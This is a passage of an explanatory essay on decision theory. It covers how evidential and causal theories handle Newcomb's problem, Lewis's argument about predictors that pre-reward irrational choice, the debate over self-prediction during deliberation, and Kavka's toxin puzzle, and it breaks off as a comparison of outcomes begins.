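# Can a decision theory tell an agent to reach an outcome that depends on how the agent decides?

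## What a decision theory recommends, and what a predictor can reward

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. In ordinary cases, an agent who wants something can get it or make it more likely by pursuing it. A student who wants to pass an exam studies, because studying makes passing more likely. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have also argued about cases in which a predictor examines the agent, forecasts something about the agent, and provides or withholds a prize accordingly, all before the agent chooses. If the agent wants the prize and pursues it in the way that works in ordinary cases, the predictor may have withheld it for that reason.

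Whether a decision theory can tell such an agent to get the prize depends on what kind of thing the theory ranks and on what the predictor was looking for.

### Acts, outcomes, dispositions and procedures

An act, or option, is something the agent can do at the moment of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats an outcome as the combination of an act and a state of the world. For example, studying and passing together make up an outcome that includes both the effort and the benefit. In a table with acts as rows and states as columns, each cell is an outcome, and the agent can choose only the row.

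A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way. It exists before the choice, so a predictor can detect it. An agent may have a disposition and never act on it, as when a person disposed to return lost wallets never finds one. An agent can act to cultivate a disposition, perhaps years before the choice, but having the disposition is not itself an act.

A decision procedure is the rule or reasoning an agent uses to choose an act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it as a set of rules and methods that takes in beliefs and goals and selects an action. Two agents can share a disposition but differ in procedure, as when two people always decline dessert, one after weighing the calories and the other because of a vow.

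### Two kinds of expected utility

Most decision theories score an act by its expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. That "if" has more than one reading. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, therefore writes the main theories as a single formula with a gap in it:

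EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The sum runs over all possibilities w, and u(w) is the utility of w. The expression cr(w : a) stands for the agent's confidence in w given the act a, in a sense of "given" still to be settled.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills the gap with ordinary conditional probability, that is, with how likely a possibility is on the supposition that the agent in fact performs the act. Written out over states s, the formula becomes:

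V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a & s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. It has several formulations, which agree in standard cases. In David Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the formula is:

U(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a & k)

Each k is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The weight P(k) is the same for every act because her act does not change which account is true. The letters V and U follow *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), where Lewis calls choosing by the evidential formula "V-rationality" and choosing by the causal one "U-rationality".

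According to *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), EDT favours the act with the best distribution over outcomes, while CDT favours the act with the best distribution holding fixed whatever lies outside the agent's control. The two theories agree for a student deciding whether to study, since studying is evidence of passing only because it helps cause the student to pass.

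### Newcomb's problem

The two theories disagree about a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The being put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. The agent knows all this, and the contents are fixed before she chooses.

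| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave the being no numerical accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares use 99 per cent, and with that figure, and with utility proportional to dollars, the evidential calculation runs as follows:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

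V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin.

Only two dependency hypotheses matter for CDT. One is that the million is there whatever the agent does, and the other is that it is absent whatever she does. Let q be her confidence in the first.

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

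Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, whatever the value of q. The predictor's accuracy enters the calculation only by shaping the agent's guess about q. The same result follows from the table without any probabilities, because the lower row has a higher payoff than the upper one in each column, which decision theorists call dominance.

EDT does depend on the accuracy, though less than one might suppose. Let the predictor be right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. One-boxing is better when

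p × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, that is, when p > 0.5005.

EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor does barely better than a coin toss. Because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000, the probability of getting the million only has to be more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The cutoff would change if the prizes had a different ratio or if utility were not linear in money.

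Many of the readers who wrote to the magazine made this calculation and thought it settled the problem. Gardner reports in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* that, of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. Professional philosophers favour both boxes slightly more often than one, by 39.0 per cent to 31.2 per cent in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

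Some of the letter writers objected that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and here they are not. Nozick had already rejected that restriction in his original essay. In his counterexample, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also produces a tendency toward scholarly behaviour. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. Yet choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has it, so reasoning from conditional probabilities favours baseball. Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the son does now can change who his father was. On his view, the legitimacy of dominance reasoning depends on whether the act influences the state.

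The example shows why someone would want a causal formula, but it does not by itself settle Newcomb's problem. Nozick admitted that whatever makes the example clear and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

### An aim is not an option

Both calculations end in a recommendation about which boxes to take. In a footnote, Meacham limits decision theory to the question of which acts an agent ought to perform. How the agent ought to reason and what she ought to prefer are separate questions, although further assumptions may connect them. On this view, a commuter who takes the faster of two roads out of habit does what the theory requires just as fully as one who calculates the expected utilities first.

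Yudkowsky and Soares draw this boundary differently. They allow their formulas to be read as constraints on an agent's beliefs, as advice, or as an algorithm that a person or a machine could carry out. In their own proposal, functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of her decision function instead of a physical act, whereas EDT and CDT, as Meacham presents them, rank acts.

Meacham describes an agent by its credences (degrees of belief), its utilities, and a set of mutually exclusive acts. In Newcomb's problem, the acts are taking one box and taking both boxes. The wish for a million dollars belongs with the utilities. It gives high numbers to the outcomes that include the million, but it doesn't add a row to the decision table, because getting the million is not one of the acts.

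*against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes two principles from Arif Ahmed's introduction to a 2018 collection on Newcomb's problem. Under the causal principle, a rational agent performs the act that she expects to bring about her aims, whereas under the evidential principle, she performs the act that gives her the strongest evidence that those aims will be met. The principles have the same structure and assume the same aims, but they differ on how an act must be related to an aim in order to serve it.

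A one-boxer may find this too strict. Lewis reports that one-boxers see the situation as a choice between a million and a thousand, which comes close to treating the outcomes as the options. With a 99 per cent predictor, the options and outcomes don't match exactly even on the one-boxers' own view, because a person who takes one box gets nothing one time in a hundred. Lewis, a two-boxer, denied that he had ever had a choice about whether to have a million, because the money was already either there or not by the time he could act.

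If the agent can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, then binding herself is an act that causes the predictor to fill the box, and CDT recommends it. But this is a different problem from Newcomb's problem, because a decision problem is defined partly by which acts are available.

Some of Gardner's correspondents tried to pursue the aim more directly. They said that if the prediction came after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try their best to decide on one box so that the predictor would detect that decision. Several hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit. A being good enough to forecast the choice would also forecast the change of mind.

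### Four things a predictor may respond to

Newcomb's predictor responds to a predicted act. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a version by James Joyce that has no boxes. On Monday a rich psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if they predicted you would refuse the bill, and nothing if they predicted you would accept it. Your reasons for refusing don't affect the deposit. Nozick's own statement of the problem slightly complicates this, because his predictor also leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by some random event. A person who takes one box because a coin landed heads gets no million. To keep the condition purely about acts, we have to count "let a coin decide" as a further act.

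The predictor may instead respond to what the agent would do if she saw particular things. In a variant of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the large box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who finds the large box empty does so because of a prediction about a situation she never faces. Parfit's hitchhiker, named after Derek Parfit, has the same structure. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and gives her a lift only after detecting that she would pay $1,000 once safe in the city.

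A reward can also depend on a theory's verdict. Lewis imagined that Newcomb's predictor adopts a new policy of leaving a million just when he predicts that the subject will make the V-irrational choice, whichever choice that is. Lewis went on to argue that this story is contradictory. In the standard problem, a predictor who rewards one-boxing is easy to confuse with one who rewards whichever choice is irrational according to CDT, because one-boxing is that choice. The two predictors would act differently if taking the second box cost the agent $1,000 instead of earning the agent $1,000. CDT would then recommend one-boxing. The first predictor would still fill the opaque box for one-boxers, but the second would fill it for two-boxers.

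Finally, the prize may depend on the agent's motive or procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes a being that rewards people who list their options in English and choose the alphabetically last one, and pays nothing to anyone who makes the same choice for another reason. If the options are "take both boxes" and "take only one box", the alphabetical rule selects one box. EDT does too, given a good predictor, but someone who took one box because EDT recommended it would get nothing. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, the payment also depends on a state of mind, because it is for intending to drink a poison and not for drinking it. A predictor could even disqualify people for wanting the prize. Two people might both leave the $1,000 on the table, one because she has worked out that people who do so end up rich, the other because he finds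 the game distasteful. Such a predictor would put the million only in his box.

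## Can a predictor reward irrational choice? Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, 1978 to 1981

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Two-boxers accept this and still hold that taking both is rational. The standard way to reconcile these claims comes from Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which circulated as a discussion paper before its publication in 1978. If someone predicts behaviour very well and pays a lot for irrational behaviour he foresees, irrational people will get rich. Their money comes from his policy and doesn't make their choices any more rational.

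Lewis agreed with this moral but changed its wording, because "reward" suggests that the irrational act causes the payment, and in Newcomb's problem the money is in place before the act. He wrote that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, meaning that the predictor, having foreseen the act, sets out the reward beforehand.

The moral helps two-boxers only if one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Meacham finds it unsatisfying for that reason. It shows that a causal theorist can consistently explain the one-boxers' wealth, but it is unsurprising that CDT approves of the acts it recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that "this problem rewards irrationality" may explain why a theory does well in a few cases when there is independent evidence against the theory. They think it begs the question when it is the only argument against a new theory.

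### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Gibbard and Harper also described a case in which EDT does no better than CDT. In Meacham's retelling, the predictor's policy and the prizes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the contents before she chooses.

Once the agent has looked inside the first box, EDT and CDT agree. If she sees the million, she is certain to get it whether she takes one box or both, so one box is worth $1,000,000 to her and both are worth $1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, the figures are $0 and $1,000. Both theories therefore recommend taking both boxes either way, and the nearly infallible predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty. Followers of both theories tend to leave with $1,000, unless they can commit to taking one box before they look. Someone who takes only the first box no matter what she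 sees tends to leave with a million, although she would also give up the $1,000 if she saw that the first box was empty. If wealth were the test of a decision theory, her theory would do better than both EDT and CDT.

The case needs a restriction on who may play. Because the contents of the first box reveal the prediction, an agent can make her choice depend on it. She may have any of four dispositions:

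| Disposition | If he predicts one box, so that the million is there | If he predicts both, so that the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | Correct | Wrong |
| Both boxes whatever she sees | Wrong | Correct |
| One box if full, both if empty | Correct | Correct |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | Wrong | Wrong |

An agent with the disposition in the last row sees the prediction and does the opposite, so even a predictor who knew everything about her could not forecast her choice correctly. A story with both her and a nearly infallible predictor is inconsistent, so the rules don't let her take the boxes. The agent in the third row causes a milder difficulty, since the predictor can make either forecast come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves her box empty. Followers of EDT and CDT both belong in the second row, so excluding the agent in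 the last row does not favour either theory.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the more general claim that it is not always possible to predict the act of an agent who is free to choose, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she does not choose at random.

Gary Drescher's transparent version avoids the problem differently. His predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, and that question has an answer for all four dispositions. The agent in the last row would take both, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

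### Lewis's predictor changes sides

Lewis asked whether one-boxers have to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to get rich and rational people not to. He would have liked this to be common ground, but he concluded with regret that one-boxers can consistently deny it.

If an agent expects a million given one choice but not the other, that choice is V-rational, provided the money outweighs her other concerns. A predictor can therefore reward a V-irrational choice in advance only if the reward is a surprise. For example, a woman who thinks she is simply choosing between $10 and $5 might take the $5 and then discover that a predictor had put a million in her account because he foresaw that choice. Her choice was V-irrational, but it would have been V-rational had she known the predictor's policy,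 as the agent in Newcomb's problem does.

Lewis's proof uses the predictor who switches to paying for V-irrational choices. If neither choice is V-irrational, he never leaves a million. He predicts as well as before, and the subject is convinced or nearly convinced that he has predicted correctly.

Let A1 be taking one box, A2 taking both, and M the presence of the million. C(M/A1) is the subject's probability for M given A1. With utility measured in dollars, the choices tie, as in Newcomb's problem, when C(M/A1) is exactly .001 higher than C(M/A2). Lewis goes through the three possibilities:

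- **Case 1: C(M/A1) < C(M/A2) + .001.** One-boxing is V-irrational. The predictor therefore leaves the million for people he expects to take one box, which means that C(M/A1) is approximately 1 and C(M/A2) approximately 0. But then C(M/A1) is much the larger of the two, contrary to the supposition.
- **Case 2: C(M/A1) = C(M/A2) + .001.** The choices tie and neither is V-irrational. The predictor never leaves a million, so both probabilities are approximately 0. Lewis takes this to contradict the difference of .001.
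- **Case 3: C(M/A1) > C(M/A2) + .001.** Two-boxing is V-irrational. The predictor leaves the million for people he expects to take both, so C(M/A1) is approximately 0 and C(M/A2) approximately 1. This also contradicts the supposition.

If the problem were possible, one of the three would have to hold. None does, so Lewis concludes that the problem is impossible. The predictor makes a choice V-rational by convincingly announcing that he will pay for it, but he has announced that he will pay for the choice that is V-irrational given the announcement.

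A predictor who pays for U-irrational choices has no such difficulty. An announcement can change q, the agent's confidence that the million is there, but CDT ranks two-boxing first whatever q is. One-boxing is therefore the U-irrational choice both before and after the announcement, and a predictor who pays for it is the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Lewis describes the original policy this way.

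Lewis calls the result a standoff. Two-boxers can go on believing that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing. One-boxers can go on disagreeing, because on their conception of rationality nobody can be sure, when choosing, that the irrational choice will pay and the rational one will not.

Lewis's claim is about what a person expects at the time of choice, so the transparent boxes, which he does not discuss, are not a counterexample. A person who sees the million and takes only that box chooses V-irrationally, and people like her predictably get rich. But when she chooses, she can already see the million and expects to have it whatever she does, so she doesn't think that only one of her choices has been rewarded in advance. Before she looks, she can foresee that people who will later choose V-irrationally are going to do better than people who follow EDT. A one-boxer can therefore use Lewis's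 result only if she applies it to the moment of choice.

### How accurate must the predictor be?

Lewis gives no figure for "approximately". The calculations that follow are not in his paper, though they use his definitions and his payoffs.

Let the subject believe that the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice she makes. In case 1, C(M/A1) is then p and C(M/A2) is 1 − p, just as in Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing is V-irrational only if p is below the same cutoff of .5005. In case 3 the two probabilities change places, and the supposition that two-boxing is V-irrational becomes

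1 − p > p + .001, that is, p < .4995.

A predictor who is right 50.05 per cent of the time is therefore accurate enough to rule out both cases. Case 1 is consistent if the predictor tosses a coin. The agent then has a one-half chance of the million whether they take one box or both, so one-boxing gives up $1,000 for nothing and is V-irrational.

This low threshold matters because many philosophers doubt that anyone could predict human choices almost perfectly, and Lewis doesn't need such accuracy for these two cases. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses how a predictor could reach significant accuracy by examining participants beforehand, and argues that people could really face a decision like Newcomb's.

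Case 2 is less secure, because .001 and 0 are both approximately 0. Suppose the subject thinks that, if she takes one box, there is one chance in a thousand that the million is there through some mistake, and that if she takes both there is no chance at all. Then

V(A1) = .001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

V(A2) = 0 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,000

and the choices tie. Neither is V-irrational, the predictor's policy is to leave nothing, and the subject is almost certain that he has left nothing. There is no contradiction here. Greater skill at forecasting would not produce one either, since in a tie the policy is to leave the box empty whatever he forecasts.

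Closing case 2 requires C(M/A1) to be below .001 whenever the choices tie. This holds if the subject is certain that the predictor understands the situation and keeps to his policy, but Lewis assumes only that she is nearly convinced of this. A larger second prize would also close the case. With $100,000 in the second box, a tie requires a difference of .1, so the choices cannot tie for a subject who is 99 per cent sure that the first box is empty whichever choice she makes. The accuracy needed for the other two cases would then rise to 55 per cent.

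This gap does not give two-boxers the example they wanted, because no choice is V-irrational in a tie, and the subject hardly expects to find a million anyway. Strictly, though, Lewis's story is contradictory only if we add a stipulation about how sure the subject is.

### A subject who is certain of being V-rational

Lewis reports an objection, raised in discussion, that the new problem is possible and that the V-rational choice in it is to take both boxes. The objector imagines a subject who reasons that she will do the V-rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million for her, so the V-rational thing is to take both boxes and get the thousand. She is certain that she will not take one box, so C(A1) = 0. The conditional probability C(M/A1), which is the ratio C(M & A1)/C(A1), is then undefined. Lewis's argument in case 1 would fail, because it requires C(M/A1) to be approximately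 1, and one-boxers would have to admit that a predictor can pre-reward irrationality without surprising anyone.

Lewis answers that a subject who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. If she is sure, she has no decision problem left, and the distinction between V-rational and V-irrational acts no longer applies for her. If she isn't sure, she must lack some knowledge of herself. She may be uncertain about her credences, her utilities, or the standards of rationality she will follow, and Lewis finds the last most plausible here. The objector therefore can't describe her as both deliberating and certain that she will do the V-rational thing.

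This rules out a probability of exactly zero. Another calculation that Lewis does not make shows that a very small probability also causes trouble. Suppose the subject is 99.9 per cent sure that she will take both boxes and believes that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. She is then 99.9 per cent sure that he has forecast her choice correctly, which seems to satisfy Lewis's description. But given that she takes one box, she expects the forecast to be wrong and the box to be empty. C(M/A1) and C(M/A2) are therefore both 0, so one-boxing is V-irrational and case 1 holds without contradiction.

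With these payoffs, Lewis can exclude all such subjects by requiring that a subject's doubt about the forecast be no more than .999 times the probability she gives to her less likely choice. For example, if she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the predictor is wrong, she has to give each choice a probability of at least slightly more than 1 per cent. A simpler remedy is to stipulate that she trusts the predictor given either choice, not just overall. In any case, the nearly certain subject isn't an example of rewarded irrationality, because she doesn't expect a million for taking one box.

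One might reply that someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of her choice has almost finished deliberating. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) discusses a similar question about agents who may fail to perform the acts they choose. He agrees that standards of rational choice have little point for an agent who believes that only one act can result however she deliberates. But he denies that they gradually lose their point as an agent approaches that condition. He thinks decision theory applies as long as the act is not inevitable. On that view, the nearly certain subject still has a real decision to make, and Lewis's proof needs the stronger stipulation about accuracy.

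### Can a deliberating agent assign probabilities to her own acts?

Lewis's reply depends on a much-debated claim about deliberation. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all.

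Lewis needs only the weak thesis, and the strong one could cause problems for him. If C(A1) doesn't exist, neither does the ratio that usually defines C(M/A1), which both EDT and Lewis's three cases use. Rabinowicz thinks EDT could still work, because an agent might have probabilities for consequences given her acts without having any for the acts themselves, as long as someone could consistently fill in the missing numbers. Lewis's argument would then still hold. It would also avoid the problem of the nearly certain subject, because an agent with no probabilities for her acts can be confident in the predictor overall only by being confident in him given each act.

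Such an agent has to be careful about what else she believes. Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities in both directions can determine the missing ones. Suppose her probability for the million is .99 given one-boxing and .01 given two-boxing, and her probability for one-boxing is .99 given the million and .01 given an empty box. Then her probability for one-boxing must be one half.

The main arguments for the strong thesis are about bets. On a common view, an agent's probability for something is the betting rate she considers fair, where the rate is the price of the bet divided by the prize. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that there is no such rate for one's own options. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee by 5 units of utility, and someone offers her bets that she will have coffee. A bet that costs 10 and pays 20 would give her a net gain of 10, so she should take it and have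 coffee. A bet that costs 1 and pays 2 has the same rate, but its gain of 1 is too small to be worth changing drinks for. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so the rate doesn't measure how likely she thinks she is to have coffee.

Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, raises a different difficulty. He considers an agent who prefers option a to option b and can buy a bet that pays S if she chooses a. She can make sure of winning, so she should be willing to pay any price up to S, and her fair betting rate for a is 1. If that rate is also her probability, she is certain that she will choose a, and by the weak thesis b is no longer an option for her. The same argument applies whenever she prefers some options to others. Her only options would always be the ones she may rationally choose, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule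 out. Levi says that a deliberating agent has no use for probabilities for her own options and cannot use them to calculate expected values, but he does not say that they are incoherent.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent who is willing to buy the bet and choose *a* together need not be willing to buy the bet when she considers it alone. If she has any doubt that she will choose *a*, she may well refuse to pay for a bet that can at best return her money. Levi replies that if she considers the bet alone, she is treating her choice as an event outside her control. She may then have a probability for that choice, but she isn't deliberating about it.

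Levi reads the description of the predictor in Newcomb's problem as giving the probability that someone chooses one box, given that the predictor has predicted it. The evidential calculation needs the reverse, the probability of the prediction given the choice, which also depends on how often the predictor makes each prediction. Suppose that 99 per cent of his predictions of each kind are correct. A one-boxer then has a 99 per cent chance of the million if he predicts one-boxing for half of his subjects, but only a 50 per cent chance if he predicts it for one in a hundred. Together with his accuracy, these frequencies also fix a probability for the agent's own choice, which the strong thesis forbids. Levi infers that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem and that EDT and CDT do not conflict over it.

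The difficulty disappears if the description gives the predictor's accuracy for each choice directly, as the calculations above do. Levi accepts theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. With those figures, such a theory would recommend taking one box.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replied to Levi's earlier work in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). He agrees that an agent must not treat the probability that she will perform an act as a reason to perform it, and that CDT does not need such probabilities to evaluate acts. But he thinks she needs them to understand herself as the cause of what she does. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) sets out his account in detail. On this account, an agent's confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls as the act comes to look better or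 worse. These beliefs tend to make themselves true, so she may hold them without the kind of evidence that other predictions require. Deliberation normally ends when she becomes certain what she will do, so Joyce's position is compatible with Lewis's reply.

Liu and Price think the dispute between Joyce and Levi is largely about terminology. Joyce counts forming an intention as partly a matter of belief, and philosophers in Levi's tradition do not. Both sides accept that a deliberating agent may disregard evidence about what she is likely to do. This is also a problem for Lewis's objector, who imagines an agent starting from a prediction about herself. That agent may set the prediction aside and ask which choice is better.

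Hájek makes the most thorough attack on the strong thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He argues that we are uncertain what we will do while we deliberate, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If the strong thesis were true, an agent's probability for ordering red wine would vanish when she started to think about the order and reappear when she had decided, although she had learned nothing in the usual way. Probabilities for other propositions would vanish too. If Hájek believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he can have no probability for her worrying while he is deciding whether to go.

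Hájek's point also affects CDT in Newcomb's problem. An agent who fully trusts the predictor believes that the million is there if and only if she takes one box. If she has no probability for her choice, she has none for the million being there, so the q in Lewis's causal formula has no value. CDT could still recommend taking both boxes, since that is better by $1,000 for every possible q, but it could not assign an expected value to either choice.

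Katia Vavova answered Hájek in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016). She grants that he finds the faults in several arguments for the thesis, but thinks he overlooks its most plausible version and the best argument for it. She asks whether an agent can rationally take account of evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deciding whether to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses an example to distinguish predicting an action from deciding on it. Neuroscientists implant a chip that controls a volunteer's thoughts and tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and predicts that she will go, but this prediction is not a decision to go.

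## Rewards for intending and for not trying: Elster and Kavka, 1981 to 1983

Newcomb's predictor rewards the act of taking one box, which anyone can do, whatever she thinks of it. Other rewards go to people who are in a certain state of mind. If a person can't enter that state by trying, she may know exactly what the reward is for, want it badly, and still be unable to earn it deliberately. The philosophers Jon Elster and Gregory Kavka described such cases in the early 1980s. Elster used everyday examples, and Kavka imagined an offer of a million dollars.

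### States that trying prevents

Elster named these states in a 1981 article, *States that are essentially by-products*, and returned to them in a chapter with the same title in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He defines them as mental or social states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. Nobody can bring them about "intelligently or intentionally", because trying to do so prevents them. Someone who takes up running for her health may make friends as a by-product, but she could also have set out to make friends, so friendship is not essentially a by-product.

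The Dadaists wanted to be spontaneous and the novelist Stendhal wanted to be natural, but a person who checks whether she is being natural is already behaving in a studied way. The obstacle is conceptual, since carefully planned behaviour isn't spontaneous, however good the performance. The obstacle to falling asleep by trying is causal. People might have been able to do it, but for most insomniacs the effort makes things worse.

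Elster describes two mistakes people make about such states. The first, which he calls the moral fallacy of by-products, is to aim at one of these states because it is useful or desirable, although the attempt is certain to fail. The second, the intellectual fallacy, is to explain someone's being in such a state as the result of her efforts, when it is a sign that she made none.

To will a state is to enter it just by deciding to. People can also bring about a state indirectly, by doing something else that they expect to cause it. An insomniac who can't will herself to sleep, for example, can take a pill. Similarly, nobody can simply decide to believe what the evidence doesn't support, but Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to attend mass and behave like believers until belief came. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, credits Elster with a discussion of such indirect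 methods.

### A million dollars for an intention

In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars for intending to drink it. The timing is as follows:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| This evening | You sign the agreement. |
| Midnight | A reliable brain scanner checks whether you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. |
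| 10 a.m. tomorrow | The million is in your bank account or it isn't, and you know which. |
| Tomorrow afternoon | You drink the toxin or leave it, as you like. |

You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and you may change your mind once you have the money. You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But drinking in the afternoon can't affect a payment that the billionaire made or withheld that morning, and you already know this the evening before. You might plan to intend now and change your mind after midnight, but Kavka points out that a person with that plan doesn't intend to drink the toxin and at most intends to intend to drink it.

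The billionaire's agreement forbids the obvious remedy, which is to give yourself a separate reason to drink. You can't sign a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. You also can't hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange to forget the relevant facts. At midnight, you can only try to form the intention by telling yourself that you will drink the toxin.

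Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people give themselves, you could win the prize just by giving yourself the command at midnight. The prize gives you a strong reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. A person's reasons for acting limit what she can intend, just as evidence limits what she can believe.

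If you could intend to drink at will, intending would have its own row in the decision table. EDT and CDT would both recommend it, because the intention causes the payment and is also evidence of it. On Kavka's account you can't intend at will, so the table has no such row. The afternoon's table has two rows, drinking and not drinking. Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. By the afternoon you know whether you have the million, and either way both theories value drinking at $10,000 less than not drinking. Both therefore recommend not drinking, and because you can foresee this, you can't form the intention.

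Kavka's agent remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to learn that earlier recipients of the offer won if and only if they drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that she is the first recipient or, in another version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. Better statistics would not have helped her much, even if she followed EDT, because drinking could be evidence about the money only if she had not looked at her account and was unsure what she had intended at midnight.

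Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model of the puzzle to find the agent's optimal choice. The result was a highly irrational option, and Wapner thinks we can learn from this failure about intention and the limits of mathematical modelling.

### What exactly blocks the intention?

Most writers agree with Kavka that an ordinary agent could not win the million just by making a decision, but they disagree about why. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, distinguishes two kinds of constraint. A metaphysical constraint makes it impossible for an attitude to be an intention. A rational constraint makes it impossible to form the intention rationally, though a hypnotist might still produce it.

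One proposal is that only reasons for doing something can be reasons for intending to do it. On this view, the billionaire's money is the wrong kind of reason. But people seem to form intentions for the benefits of having them. Someone who can't stop wondering which of two films to see tonight may pick one now so that she can get on with her work. She gets that benefit from deciding, even if the film is later cancelled.

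A weaker proposal allows such benefits to count, as long as the agent also expects to have some good reason to do what she intends. Rudy-Hiller attributes this view to Kavka. Alfred Mele gives the main counterexample in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992). Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he finds. He controls only whether he drinks it intentionally or unintentionally, and normally he doesn't care which. His intentions also persist until he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted can form the intention to drink. He knows he will have no reason to revoke it tomorrow, because he will drink the toxin anyway. He wins the million even though nothing will justify drinking when the time comes.

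Mele's explanation is that nobody can intend to do something she is convinced she won't even try to do. Ordinary agents are convinced that they won't try to drink the toxin, but Ted isn't. Rudy-Hiller accepts the example but thinks there is a deeper explanation. On his view, an agent can't intend an act if she believes she will have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. Ted has such a motive, even though it doesn't justify drinking.

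On either account, whether an agent can get the money depends partly on what she believes she will do later. Someone who wrongly thinks she must drink the toxin to keep the money may have no trouble intending to drink it. The scanner would detect a real intention, and she would be paid. An agent who understands the offer and expects to act sensibly tomorrow can't form the same intention.

### Could it be rational to drink?

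*On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* sets out Kavka's argument in numbered steps and lists three ways to resist it. One could show that the agent can form the intention, that she can drink the toxin, or that drinking it is rational.

Gauthier argues that drinking the toxin is rational. In his version, the money arrives at midnight if a shrewd donor believes that the agent sincerely intends to drink the toxin at eight the next morning. In his general theory, Gauthier judges ways of deliberating by how well an agent's life goes if she uses them. By this standard, an agent who has sincerely formed the intention to drink should act compatibly with it, provided she expects to do better by intending and drinking than if she had never formed the intention.

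If the illness costs you the equivalent of $10,000, there are three results to compare:

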